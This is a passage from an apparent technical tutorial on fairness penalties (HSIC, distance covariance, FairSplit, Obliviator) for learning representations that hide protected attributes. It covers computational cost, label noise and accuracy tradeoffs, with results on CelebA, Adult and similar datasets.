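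Noise from a rare group doesn't necessarily ruin training, since it partly averages out over many steps. Shkabrii and colleagues resampled the CelebA photographs so that one gender made up only 5% of the training data, and kept the batch size at 128. Without a penalty, the demographic parity gap was 54.0 points. FairSplit reduced it to 18.2, almost the same as its result with the original mix of men and women, and an HSIC penalty on the predictions reduced it to 19.4. They applied the penalty for only 100 steps, so it used about 640 images of the smaller group, or about six per batch. This is encouraging for a head's decisions, but the experiment didn't test whether a later classifier could recover gender.

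*Stratified batches* deal with the problem by drawing a fixed number of people from each group. This doesn't change what marginal independence means, because sampling a group more often doesn't change the distribution of Z within it. But it does change the strength of the penalty, so λ needs retuning. For the same difference between the groups, going from a 5% group to equal groups multiplies squared distance covariance by about 28. Stratifying also changes the mix of people in the task loss, which we can correct by weighting each person or by computing the task loss on a separate, ordinary batch.

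Balancing the batch on the task label as well is riskier. If half the people in each group have Y = 1, the batch comes from an artificial population with no base-rate gap, and a representation that is independent of S in that population can still depend on S in the real one. Balancing on both is safe only for a conditional penalty, which compares people with the same label.

### Splitting the batch by label

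A conditional penalty is computed among people with the same value of Y, which leaves fewer members of small groups to compare. If a group makes up 5% of the data and 20% of its members have Y = 1, a batch of 128 contains on average 1.3 members of that group with Y = 1, and a batch of 1,024 contains about ten.

Shi and colleagues estimate distance covariance separately for each label, skip any label with fewer than four people in the batch, and combine the rest. They weight each label by the number of sets of four people it contains, which gives common labels far more weight than their share of the data. With 102 negatives and 26 positives in a batch, the negatives get about 284 times as much weight. If the positives were the qualified applicants in a hiring model, the penalty would barely respond to unequal treatment of them. Huang and Liu use a version that multiplies each person's term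 by the fourth power of the estimated density of their label, which has a similar effect.

The weights don't change what a true value of zero means, but they matter because training doesn't reduce the penalty all the way to zero. Giving each label the same weight is better when errors on the rarer label are the main concern, provided the batches are large enough or stratified by label and group.

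### Memory and time

A matrix of distances or similarities between n people has n² entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, one matrix takes about 4 MB for a batch of 1,024 people and 10 GB for 50,000. Training has to keep several such matrices in memory to compute gradients, so an ordinary batch fits easily but the whole dataset usually doesn't.

Computing time also grows with the square of the batch size. Computing all the distances between n vectors with m coordinates takes about n²m multiplications, or 8.4 million for a batch of 128 vectors with 512 coordinates. ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, uses each weight at least once per image, so one pass over the same batch takes at least 1.4 billion multiplications. The penalty therefore adds negligible time when the encoder is large and the batch is moderate. The added time becomes noticeable when the encoder is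 small, as with tabular data, or when the batch has many thousands of people.

Several penalty terms can share some of this computation. Takeishi and Kawahara (2019), in *Knowledge-Based Regularization in Generative Modeling*, use many HSIC comparisons in one loss and point out that computation grows with the number of comparisons unless values are reused. With several protected attributes, we compute the matrix for Z only once. The matrices for S never change during training, so we can compute any row sums we need in advance.

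Huang and Liu's conditional distance covariance takes longer to compute because it uses a separately weighted distance covariance around each person's label. Its matrix form multiplies n × n matrices, which takes time of order n³. When Y has only a few values, splitting the batch by label is much faster.

Measuring dependence after training is easier because there are no gradients to keep. The unbiased formula needs only row sums, totals and the sum of products, so a program can process a few hundred rows of the distance matrix at a time and then discard them. For 50,000 people and 512 coordinates, this takes about 1.3 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

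### Faster methods

If Z and S are both single numbers, sorting lets us compute distance covariance exactly without looking at every pair. Once the values are in order, we can get a person's total distance to everyone else from the number of smaller values and their sum. The sum of the products of Z and S distances is harder to compute because it depends on whether each pair is in the same order in Z and in S, but a tree structure can keep track of this. Huo and Székely's method takes O(n log n) time and O(n) memory.

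On a laptop, their method was slower than the direct calculation for small samples (0.0024 seconds against 0.0008 for 64 people). It became faster at 512 people and was three times as fast at 2,048. The direct method ran out of memory at 4,096 people, while theirs handled 1,048,576 in 204 seconds. *A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation* (2018) gives a simpler method whose running time grows at the same rate. Both methods suit a penalty that compares a prediction score with age, but neither works directly on a vector.

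*A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation* suggests *random projections* for vectors, which means measuring how far each representation lies along a random direction and running the fast method on the resulting numbers. The average result over all directions, multiplied by a known constant, equals the distance covariance of the full vectors. Using a limited number of directions adds error that shrinks as one over the square root of their number. A random direction can easily miss a difference confined to a few of several hundred coordinates, so using few projections gives a noisy penalty.

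**Random Fourier features.** These replace the Gaussian kernel's infinite feature list with D random waves, each of the form

$$\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\langle\omega,z\rangle + b)$$

where ω is a random frequency, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ, and b is a random shift. The dot product of two people's lists is an estimate of their kernel similarity. If k is the true similarity, the variance of the estimate is (1 − k² + k⁴/2)/D, so with 100 features each similarity has a standard error of between 0.07 and 0.10. HSIC is then just the sum of squared covariances between the features of Z and those of S. Using D features for each takes time of order nD² and avoids the n × n matrices entirely.

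In *Bipartite Graph Variational Auto-Encoder with Fair Latent Representation*, Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2024) used this method on data from volunteers in France who photograph insects visiting flowers. Experienced volunteers record more insects, so the researchers wanted embeddings that didn't depend on experience, a continuous attribute. For 10,000 observations with four coordinates each, computing HSIC and its gradient 1,000 times on an ordinary processor took about 7.9 seconds with random features and about 35 minutes with the full matrices.

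The approximation was less accurate when the variables were independent, which is what training aims for. It still worked as a penalty in the simulations. An HSIC test rejected independence in none of the 100 runs with the penalty, compared with 81 runs with an adversarial network instead and all 100 runs with neither.

A fixed set of random features also weakens the guarantee. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but its approximation by 100 fixed features is not, so the encoder could in principle keep information about S at frequencies the set leaves out. Drawing new frequencies at every step prevents the encoder from adapting to one set.

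**Low-rank approximation.** The *Nyström method* picks r people as landmarks and estimates the similarity between every pair of people from everyone's similarities to the landmarks. For n people, it takes time of order nr² and memory of order nr. It also works for distance covariance, using the distance kernel.

The approximate HSIC is never higher than the full biased HSIC, because the method only discards variation. For a Gaussian kernel on Z and two equal groups with one-hot codes, the shortfall is at most half the average of 1 − k̂(z, z), where k̂(z, z) is the approximate similarity of a person to themselves and should be 1. This bound takes little compute, so it is a good check on whether r is large enough. Random landmarks tend to cover rare groups poorly, since 100 landmarks would include only about five people from a group that makes up 5% of the data.

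**Blocks.** The simplest method averages unbiased estimates from separate blocks of B people, as the block test behind MMD-B-Fair does. For N people, this takes time of order NB instead of N². When Z and S are independent, the typical error is proportional to 1/√(NB), compared with 1/N for the full calculation, so splitting the data into 100 blocks cuts the work by a factor of 100 but makes the error ten times larger. When Z and S are clearly dependent, the loss of precision is much smaller. Ordinary training on batches is also a block estimate, except that the encoder changes between blocks.

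Most training runs don't need these shortcuts. They make sense for batches of many thousands, which mainly arise when a protected group is rare or when the data form one large network that is hard to divide.

### Measured training times

Shkabrii and colleagues timed complete training runs on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU. Without a penalty, a run took 11.4 seconds on Adult and 27.7 seconds on CelebA. Huang and Liu timed distance covariance penalties on the same datasets, and their runs without a penalty took 56 seconds on Adult and 44 minutes 38 seconds on CelebA. The table gives each method's time relative to the unpenalised run in the same experiment. The two distance covariance rows use Huang and Liu's figures.

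| Method | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC on predictions | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Distance covariance on predictions | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Conditional distance covariance on predictions | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| FairSplit | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Adversarial training | 0.93 | 1.03 |

Plain HSIC and distance covariance penalties added 2% to 5% to training time. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from noise, since adversarial training ran 7% faster on Adult than training with no penalty, even though it trains a second network. Shkabrii and colleagues applied each penalty only in the last 100 of 150 steps. If the extra time came entirely from those steps, using HSIC throughout would add roughly 7% on Adult instead of 5%.

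The more elaborate methods take longer, though not always because of the dependence measure. On CelebA, FairSplit spent most of its extra time on one pass through the training set to decide how to split the embedding. The HSIC calculations and later updates to the split added only about 3%. On Adult, where the encoder is small and the batches have 1,024 people, HSIC accounted for most of the extra time. Huang and Liu also timed FairDisCo, which took 6 minutes 22 seconds on Adult, but it trains a variational autoencoder, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much time its penalty adds.

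Both simple penalties in the table apply to predictions. Applying them to a representation with hundreds of coordinates means more computation for each distance, but the multiplication counts above suggest that the penalties will still need little computation compared with a large encoder. Searching for a good λ will probably add more, since trying ten values means training the model ten times.

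## Building the penalty into a model

How to add the penalty depends mainly on whether the encoder can still be trained. If it can, the penalty can shape the encoder directly. Otherwise, the penalty has to act on the finished embeddings.

### Training the encoder and head together

Deep Fair Learning, the method of Shi and colleagues, trains both parts on one loss:

$$\text{cross-entropy}(Y,\hat Y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z,S) - \mu\,\mathrm{dCov}^2(Z,Y)$$

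The last term rewards dependence between Z and the one-hot task label. This objective is the marginal form. The conditional form, which all the main experiments use, replaces the middle term with a weighted sum of the distance covariances between Z and S within each label.

The inputs are features from a fixed model, such as the 768 numbers that the language model BERT produces for a text. Each training step does the following:

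1. Pass a batch of features through the encoder and clip every coordinate of the result to between −10 and 10.
2. Pass the clipped vectors through the head, a single linear layer, and compute the cross-entropy.
3. Compute the unbiased squared distance covariance between Z and S within each label, and between Z and Y over the whole batch.
4. Add up the terms and take one gradient step on the encoder and head together.

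The encoder's output has the same number of coordinates as its input, so the new vectors can replace the old ones in existing software. Training requires X, Y and S for every person in the training data.

The conditional form needs care when there are many labels. For Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies with 28 occupations, Shi and colleagues doubled the batch to 256 people so that each batch would include more occupations. But they weight each occupation in proportion to the fourth power of its share. Professors make up 30% of the dataset, so an occupation with a 3% share gets one ten-thousandth of the weight that professors get, and the penalty mostly hides gender among professors.

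The reward for dependence on Y seems unnecessary. Removing it on Bias in Bios changed accuracy from 78.1% to 77.9% and the average gap in true positive rates from 9.1 to 9.0 points. The reward can also disrupt training, because distance covariance grows with the scale of Z. When the weighted reward exceeds the weighted penalty, the encoder can lower their combined loss by expanding Z until its coordinates reach the clipping limits. A clipped coordinate has a gradient of zero, so training can no longer adjust it for that person. Starting with μ = 0 and normalising Z is simpler.

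Shi and colleagues also tried moving the penalty from Z to the head's outputs with the same weight. Accuracy dropped to 64.8%, and the gap in true positive rates fell to 5.1 points. This doesn't settle which location is better, because distances between outputs and distances between representations have different scales, so the same weight can have a very different effect in each location.

Several protected attributes can be combined in one vector. On CelebA, where the model predicted youth, the largest gap between men's and women's cumulative score distributions fell from 49.7 points to 11.1 when gender was the only protected attribute. It fell only to 23.3 when the vector also included black hair and pale skin.

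### Splitting the representation

FairSplit gives information about S somewhere to go. A *mask* b, with a 0 or 1 for each coordinate, divides Z into a part Z_h that the head reads and a remainder Z_r that it doesn't. Shkabrii and colleagues minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \rho_h\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_h,S) - \rho_r\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z_r,S) + \kappa_h V_Y(Z_h) + \kappa_r V_S(Z_r)$$

V_Y(Z_h) is the sum of squared distances between each person's Z_h and the average Z_h for people with the same label. V_S(Z_r) is the same sum for Z_r, using the average for each protected group. These two terms make Z_h cluster by label and Z_r cluster by protected group.

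Gradient descent can't train a mask of zeros and ones, so FairSplit computes it with a formula. For coordinate j, let V_j^Y be the sum of squared deviations from the label averages and V_j^S the sum from the group averages. If b_j can take any value between 0 and 1, the two clustering terms, with equal weights, contribute

$$b_j^2\,V_j^Y + (1-b_j)^2\,V_j^S$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives b_j V_j^Y = (1 − b_j) V_j^S, and therefore

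$$b_j = \frac{V_j^S}{V_j^Y + V_j^S}$$

One pass over the training data sets the initial mask. Each batch then has two updates:

1. Hold the mask fixed, update moving averages of the label and group centres, and take a gradient step on the encoder and head.
2. Hold the encoder fixed, apply the formula to the batch, blend the result into a moving average with rate 0.99, and round it to 0 or 1.

After rounding, the head reads a coordinate if the label explains more of its variance than the group does. This is a weak test of fairness. If the label explains 50% of a coordinate's variance and the group explains 40%, b is 0.6/1.1 = 0.55 and the head still reads it. The formula also can't detect differences between groups that have the same average. In the four-type population, where z is 0 or 2 for S = 0 and always 1 for S = 1, the group explains none of the variance. If the label explains any,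 the mask passes this coordinate to the head, even though it reveals S completely.

An experiment on CelebA confirms that the mask is not enough on its own. Without the HSIC penalty on Z_h, the demographic parity gap was 51.7 points, close to the 52.8 of an ordinary model. Applying HSIC to the whole representation, with no mask, reduced the gap to 26.6. Adding the mask reduced it to 22.2, and adding the two terms that act on Z_r reduced it to 18.3, all with similar average precision. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the ordinary penalty, and the split adds a smaller but useful amount.

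The penalty weight ρ_h also has the greatest effect on fairness. The weight κ_h has little effect, while κ_r and ρ_r mainly determine how many coordinates the head can read. In the selected CelebA model, the head reads 334 of 512 coordinates.

Anyone sharing FairSplit embeddings should leave out Z_r, which is trained to contain S. Shkabrii and colleagues add that the model's parameters need protection too, since someone with the encoder can recompute Z_r.

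### Repairing finished embeddings

Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, transforms a fixed model's embeddings in rounds of two steps each. Let X be the original embedding and U the embedding at the start of the current round, so U = X in the first round.

**Train an encoder.** A small network with one hidden layer turns U into Z. It minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) - \tau_Y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y) - \tau_U\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,U) - \tau_X\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X)$$

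Without task labels, the objective omits the Y term, and the last two terms must preserve any useful information. These terms also help when labels are available. HSIC adds up the squared strengths of many separate relationships, so training can discard information weakly related to Y while barely worsening the objective. The same information may be more strongly related to U or X, in which case discarding it would worsen the objective more.

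**Solve an eigenvalue problem.** The second step looks for functions of Z that have strong covariance with functions of U, X and Y but none with any function of S in the chosen kernel space. Represent each variable by a finite list of kernel features, and let C_{YZ} be the matrix of covariances between the features of Y and those of Z. For a function of Z with weights w, the largest squared covariance with a function of Y of norm 1 is |C_{YZ}w|². The columns of Q are a basis for all the weights that satisfy C_{SZ}w = 0. The best functions are then the leading eigenvectors v of

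$$Q^\top\big(C_{UZ}^\top C_{UZ} + \tau'_X\,C_{XZ}^\top C_{XZ} + \tau'_Y\,C_{YZ}^\top C_{YZ}\big)Q\,v = \eta\,v$$

Each eigenvector provides one coordinate of the next round's U. On Bias in Bios, Akbari and colleagues kept the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues were at least one ten-thousandth of the largest. They repeated the rounds until the best of several attacks did little better than always guessing the larger group.

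### Why one kernel projection is not enough

The eigenvalue step is a form of linear erasure inside a kernel space, and it would be tempting to stop after doing it once. The four-type population shows what goes wrong. A Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives each value of z a feature vector φ(z). The two group averages differ by

$$\phi(1) - \tfrac12\big(\phi(0)+\phi(2)\big)$$

Linear erasure projects this direction out of every vector. Afterwards, φ(1) is exactly halfway between φ(0) and φ(2). Along the line through these three points, people with S = 1 are at 0 and people with S = 0 are at −0.66 or 0.66.

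No linear rule applied to these erased features beats a constant guess, but the rule "S = 0 if the position is more than 0.3 from the middle" is always right. Erasure in the kernel space has reproduced the problem we started with, where the averages are equal but S can still be fully recovered from the features.

Applying a new Gaussian kernel to the erased positions gives an HSIC of 0.012, so the first projection left some dependence that a second kernel can detect. Repeating the projection alone would not help, because the three positions would move closer together but never coincide. The encoder is needed because it can map people from different groups to the same position. Obliviator's encoder therefore minimises HSIC on its own output, with a kernel applied after the transformation. This is a harder problem and has no closed-form solution.

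The eigenvalue step still helps because it drops directions that contribute little and rescales the rest, which makes the useful information easier for the next encoder to find. Akbari and colleagues tested whether one long training run could replace the rounds, using encoders with one or four hidden layers on Bias in Bios. Accuracy at predicting gender and occupation fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender was hidden.

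Obliviator uses random Fourier features so that it can train on the whole training set at each step, which worked better than using exact kernels on small batches. It sets the bandwidth with the median heuristic. To stop the encoder from changing HSIC by rescaling Z, Akbari and colleagues tried either giving each coordinate a variance of 1 or normalising each person's vector. Normalising the vectors worked better.

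Removing the last of the protected information takes longest. With BERT embeddings and task labels, cutting the best attack's accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 27 seconds on one graphics processor. Cutting it from 60% to the accuracy of always guessing the larger group took another 488 seconds. After fitting, a new person's embedding has to pass through every encoder and every set of eigenvectors in order, so all of them must be kept.

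### Solving for the encoder in one step

Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid gradient descent altogether. Their encoder is a kernel function of the input, with each coordinate of Z a weighted sum of the input's kernel features. Written with a single penalty weight, it maximises

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z,Y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z,S)$$

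Dep is HSIC with a linear kernel on Z. It adds up the squared covariances between the coordinates of Z and the kernel features of Y or S.

The linear kernel is what makes an exact solution possible. Let Φ be the matrix of centred input features, with one row per person, and let K_Y and K_S be the centred kernel matrices of Y and S. A coordinate with weights w has the values Φw, and its contribution to Dep(Z, S) is wᵀΦᵀK_SΦw/n². The objective is therefore quadratic in w. Without a constraint, larger weights would always give larger values, so the method fixes the variance of each coordinate plus γ times the squared length of w. It also keeps different coordinates from duplicating one another. The solutions are the eigenvectors of

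$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Phi^\top(K_Y - \lambda K_S)\Phi\,w = \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\Phi^\top\Phi + \gamma I\right)w$$

An eigenvector with positive η adds more dependence on Y than weighted dependence on S, so the representation should include it and leave out the rest. With one-hot labels, the number of positive eigenvalues is at most the number of classes minus one, so Z is a single number for a yes-or-no task.

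Here is a small example with a linear encoder and γ = 0. The input has two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. The first has covariance 0.4 with Y and 0.3 with S, and the second has covariance 0.2 with Y and 0 with S. Using Y and S as single columns, the matrix on the left is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.16 - 0.09\lambda & 0.08\\ 0.08 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

At λ = 0, the best w is (0.89, 0.45), and Z has covariance 0.45 with Y and 0.27 with S. At λ = 5, the best w is (0.22, 0.97), and the covariances fall to 0.28 with Y and 0.07 with S. As λ grows further, Z approaches the second feature alone.

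The solution is the global optimum of this objective, and finding it requires no learning rate, batches or random starting point. Trying another λ only requires solving the eigenvalue problem again, since the kernel matrices don't change. For large datasets, random features keep Φ small.

The drawback is a weaker measure of dependence, which detects only differences in the average of Z. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti therefore assume that low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are approximately normal. For two groups, equal averages guarantee independence if Z is normal within each group and has the same covariance matrix in both. The four-type population is far from normal, and Z still contains information about S, as it did after the kernel projection.

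### Choosing a construction

| Construction | Data for fitting | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Fair Learning | Inputs, Y and S | A known task whose representation other people will reuse |
| FairSplit | Inputs, Y and S | Fair decisions by the model's own head |
| Obliviator | Embeddings and S; Y optional | Hiding S in vectors from a fixed model |
| Closed-form encoder | Input features, Y and S | A quick baseline, or tracing the effect of many values of λ |

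Joint training is possible even when the base model is fixed. Shi and colleagues always train a new encoder on top of fixed features, and Shkabrii and colleagues did the same with features from the image model CLIP. Obliviator is the only one of the four that can run without task labels, which matters when the people releasing the vectors don't know how others will use them.

For a first attempt with a trainable encoder, a plain penalty on all of Z is easiest to debug. FairSplit has four weights to tune, and its demographic parity gap on CelebA was 8 points smaller than the plain penalty's.

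### Train on the task first

At the start of training, Z contains little information about Y, so the encoder can remove the penalty by giving everyone nearly the same vector, which barely increases the task loss. Applying the penalty this early can therefore push the encoder towards a useless solution.

Shkabrii and colleagues found in preliminary tests that fairness penalties worked better on a classifier that had already learned the task, so they added the penalty only after step 50. They also restarted the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule at that point. Without the restart, the penalty would have led to only small updates, because the schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold after 50 steps.

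Akbari and colleagues warn that an encoder pretrained too long without the penalty can store S in a complicated form that smooth kernel functions have difficulty detecting. For Obliviator, they recommend at most a few passes without the penalty on S, and only if the encoder would otherwise lose too much information.

### Choosing λ under an accuracy floor

There is no correct λ, because the weight expresses how much accuracy someone is willing to lose. It is easier to state that loss directly and let the data determine λ:

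1. Train the model without a penalty and record its performance on validation data.
2. Set a floor, such as 95% of that performance, before looking at any fairness results.
3. Train with a range of values of λ, using several random seeds for each.
4. Among the values that meet the floor, choose the one with the lowest average gap or attack accuracy on validation data.
5. Measure the chosen model once on separate test data.

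Shkabrii and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both set a floor at 95% of the unpenalised model's performance, and this floor largely determines the outcome. On CelebA, the unpenalised model's average precision was 84.5%, which puts the floor at 80.3%, and FairSplit's was 80.4%. On Adult, the floor and FairSplit's average precision were both 72.9%. Performance fell almost as far as the floor allowed, so anyone who would not accept a 5% loss would need a higher floor.

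The performance measure also matters, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can pass a floor on plain accuracy, which Shi and colleagues use. Their unpenalised model is right 77.7% of the time on Adult, which puts the floor at about 73.8%. Roughly 75% of people in Adult have incomes of $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts this for everyone would pass, with a gap of zero. Shkabrii and colleagues use average precision, which for a constant score equals the share of positives, about 25% on Adult. A collapsed model would clearly fail that floor, and it would also fail a floor on balanced accuracy.

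Published values of λ are a poor guide. With the same selection rule, Shkabrii and colleagues chose weights of 50 to 300 for an HSIC penalty on predictions and 0.3 to 1.3 for FairSplit's normalised version on the same four datasets. Shi and colleagues weight the task terms by α and the penalty by 1 − α, so λ = (1 − α)/α. Their chosen λ ranges from 0.43 on Bias in Bios to 9 on Bank, a dataset about selling bank deposits. Since 9 was the largest λ they tried, a larger one might have done better on Bank. A sensible search starts with values a factor of ten apart, then tries more values in the promising range, and goes further if the best value is the smallest or largest tried.

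The quantity to minimise in step 4 should match the aim, so if the aim is secrecy, it should be attack accuracy. If the aim is fairness, the choice of measure matters because a larger λ doesn't improve every one. When Shkabrii and colleagues raised FairSplit's penalty weight past its chosen value, the demographic parity gap kept falling but the equalised odds gap rose slightly, as one would expect from a marginal penalty.

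### Recognising failed training

The penalty can fall even when training isn't working, so it helps to record four quantities on validation data during training: task performance, an unbiased estimate of the penalty, the median distance between representations, and the balanced accuracy of a freshly trained attack.

**Collapse** occurs when the representations become nearly identical and the head gives everyone the same prediction. The parity gap is then zero, so a collapsed run can look like the best one. When Shkabrii and colleagues removed the HSIC penalty from FairSplit on CelebA, the head was left with only 25 of 512 coordinates on average, and one run in five ended with a constant prediction. The share of positive predictions and the variance of Z both reveal a collapse. Possible remedies are using a smaller λ, training longer on the task alone before adding the penalty, or weakening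 other terms that compress Z.

If the penalty and the median distance both fall steadily while task performance and attack accuracy hardly change, the encoder is probably shrinking Z instead of hiding S. Normalising Z removes the incentive to shrink it, but the head or the shared output should also use the normalised version, so that the penalty applies to the vector that is actually used or shared.

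A penalty can level off while an attack still recovers S. Shuffling S among the validation people a few hundred times, and recomputing the penalty each time, shows which values count as zero. If the unshuffled value is clearly above that range, λ may be too small, or the task may need the same information that reveals S. If it falls within the range, the measure is missing some of the dependence, perhaps because the bandwidth is too wide or a few large coordinates dominate the distances. In that case, rescaling the coordinates, adding narrower kernels and using more people are worth trying before raising λ, which multiplies a weak signal and its noise equally.

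If the penalty is low on the training data but not on data from new people, the encoder has overfitted the training sample, and a larger λ could make this worse.

The attack can also miss information that remains. After one of the single-run experiments with Obliviator's encoder, small neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine with a narrow kernel was right about 80% of the time. When Akbari and colleagues reduced the dimension of the vectors, the networks reached similar accuracy, so the original vectors still contained the information in a form that was hard for the networks to learn.

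### Wrong and missing attribute labels

All four constructions need S for fitting, and real records of sex, race or age contain errors and blanks. Shkabrii and colleagues tested FairSplit on CelebA with gender labels that they flipped or deleted at random. People with deleted labels still counted towards the task loss, but not towards the terms that involve S. The researchers kept the weights on all the loss terms the same.

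| Gender labels | Demographic parity gap (points) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.8 | 84.5 |
| Clean | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| 10% flipped | 28.3 | 82.8 |
| 30% flipped | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 | 81.0 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| 50% missing | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| 70% missing | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| All shuffled | 53.4 | 85.4 |

Wrong labels were far more harmful than missing ones. Flipping 10% of the labels raised the gap about as much as deleting 30%, and flipping 30% removed the entire benefit.

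A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose each label of a two-valued S is flipped with probability p, regardless of anything else about the person. Write S̃ for the recorded label. Its expected value, given the true one, is

$$E[\tilde S \mid S] = p + (1-2p)S$$

Every covariance between S̃ and a feature of Z is therefore 1 − 2p times the covariance with the true S. HSIC adds up squared covariances, so

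$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,\tilde S) = (1-2p)^2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S)$$

The penalty keeps 64% of its original strength when 10% of labels are flipped, 16% when 30% are flipped, and none when 50% are flipped. Squared distance covariance shrinks by the same factor. Normalisation changes this factor only slightly on CelebA, where the two groups are similar in size.

The formula also implies that, unless p is exactly one half, the penalty on the recorded labels is zero only when Z is independent of the true S. Random errors therefore weaken the penalty without changing its target, so a larger λ should recover some of the benefit, though it will also amplify the noise from each batch. Shkabrii and colleagues didn't retune the weights, so their result at 30% may be too pessimistic. In FairSplit, flipped labels also pull the two group averages together, so the mask gives the head more of the coordinates that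 reveal S, and a larger penalty weight would not fix this.

Labeling errors are often not random. If someone guesses gender from names or photographs, the mistakes depend on the input, and the calculation no longer holds. A representation can then be independent of the guessed gender and still reveal the true one. Missing labels can also cause problems. If people who decline to give their ethnicity differ from those who give it, hiding ethnicity in the second group does not guarantee that it is hidden in the first. The best protection against both problems is to keep a small sample with carefully checked labels out of training and use it to measure the gap and the attack against the true values.

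## What the penalty costs in accuracy

Some of the accuracy loss from a penalty is unavoidable given the labels. A better method can recover only the part that occurs because training falls short of the best model the data allow.

### The unavoidable part

If two groups have different base rates, no model can predict every label correctly and also satisfy demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference between their base rates.

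For group s, let r_s be the share of people with a positive label, p_s the share with a positive prediction, and e_s the error rate. If 30% of a group has a positive label but only 20% gets a positive prediction, the model must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, e_s is at least |r_s − p_s|, so

$$|r_1-r_0| \le |r_1-p_1| + |p_1-p_0| + |p_0-r_0| \le e_1 + |p_1-p_0| + e_0$$

Rearranging gives

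$$e_0 + e_1 \ge \text{base-rate gap} - \text{demographic parity gap}$$

If the representation Z is independent of the protected attribute S, every prediction head trained on Z has a parity gap of zero, and its error rates in the two groups sum to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

Suppose 30% of men and 11% of women have a positive label, which is close to the rates in the Adult dataset. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 19 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.5% or more. A model that gives 20% of each group a positive prediction must be wrong about at least 10% of men and 9% of women.

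The bound weights both groups equally, whereas overall accuracy weights them by size. If women make up a third of the data, the most accurate model that satisfies parity gives 30% of everyone a positive prediction. It can be right about every man and wrong about 19% of women, which gives an overall error of 6.3%. Training for overall accuracy therefore favours putting the unavoidable errors on the smaller group, which is a good reason to report each group's error rate separately.

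### Where the bound does not apply

The bound sets a minimum on the sum of the two groups' error rates, not on the accuracy lost to the penalty. If a model already gets 20% of each group wrong, its error rates sum to 40 points, so a minimum of 19 points doesn't by itself force it to make more mistakes. The bound matters most when the task is easy and the unpenalised model is nearly perfect.

Reducing the parity gap doesn't force a model to make errors while that gap is larger than the base-rate gap. On the CelebA attractiveness task, the base-rate gap is 40.0 points and the unpenalised model's parity gap is 52.8. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that a model can remove the 12.8-point excess without any forced error. Adversarial training reduced the parity gap to 45.9 points, and average precision rose slightly, from 84.5% to 84.9%.

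The bound concerns marginal independence. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds whatever the base rates are, because everyone with the same label gets the same prediction. It also has zero error in both groups, so it satisfies accuracy parity, the requirement of equal error rates that *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) offers as an alternative to demographic parity.

Error here means disagreement with the recorded labels. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women are truly qualified, but biased records mark only 11% of women as qualified. A model that classifies everyone correctly satisfies demographic parity, but its measured error is 0% for men and 19% for women, only because the women's labels are wrong.

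*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) compares a fair model with an unfair one on synthetic data that includes both the true outcomes and biased labels. The fair model was less accurate on the biased labels but about as accurate on the true outcomes, and it discriminated much less. Accuracy loss can also come from real differences in base rates, and a benchmark with only one set of labels can't distinguish these from label bias.

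### Changing only the base-rate gap

Shkabrii and colleagues tested how base rates affect the accuracy loss on a single task, because comparisons across datasets also reflect differences in size and difficulty. The task was to predict whether a person in a CelebA photograph is smiling, with gender as the protected attribute. They resampled the photographs to change the base-rate gap while holding constant the number of photographs, the share of smiling people, the share of each gender and FairSplit's penalty weights. The last column applies the bound above to FairSplit's results.

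| Base-rate gap | Parity gap, no penalty | Parity gap, FairSplit | Loss in average precision | Minimum sum of group errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 |

The unpenalised model's average precision was at least 97.5% throughout, so the task is easy enough that the bound should matter. The loss grew more than sevenfold as the base-rate gap rose from 5 to 45 points. The table probably understates this growth, because FairSplit left a much larger parity gap in the later rows than in the earlier ones, and reaching 0.7 points in every row would have needed a stronger penalty in the later ones.

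### Costs on standard datasets

FairSplit's main results come from four datasets. In UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the task is to place each person in one of three age bands, and the protected attribute is race, divided into three groups. In COMPAS, the protected attribute combines gender and age into four groups. The performance measure for UTKFace is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the other three datasets, it is average precision.

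| Dataset | Performance (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.7 → 72.9 | 19.4 → 1.0 |
| CelebA, attractive | 84.5 → 80.4 | 52.8 → 18.3 |
| UTKFace | 73.8 → 70.4 | 27.9 → 12.6 |
| COMPAS | 69.1 → 66.8 | 35.2 → 16.8 |

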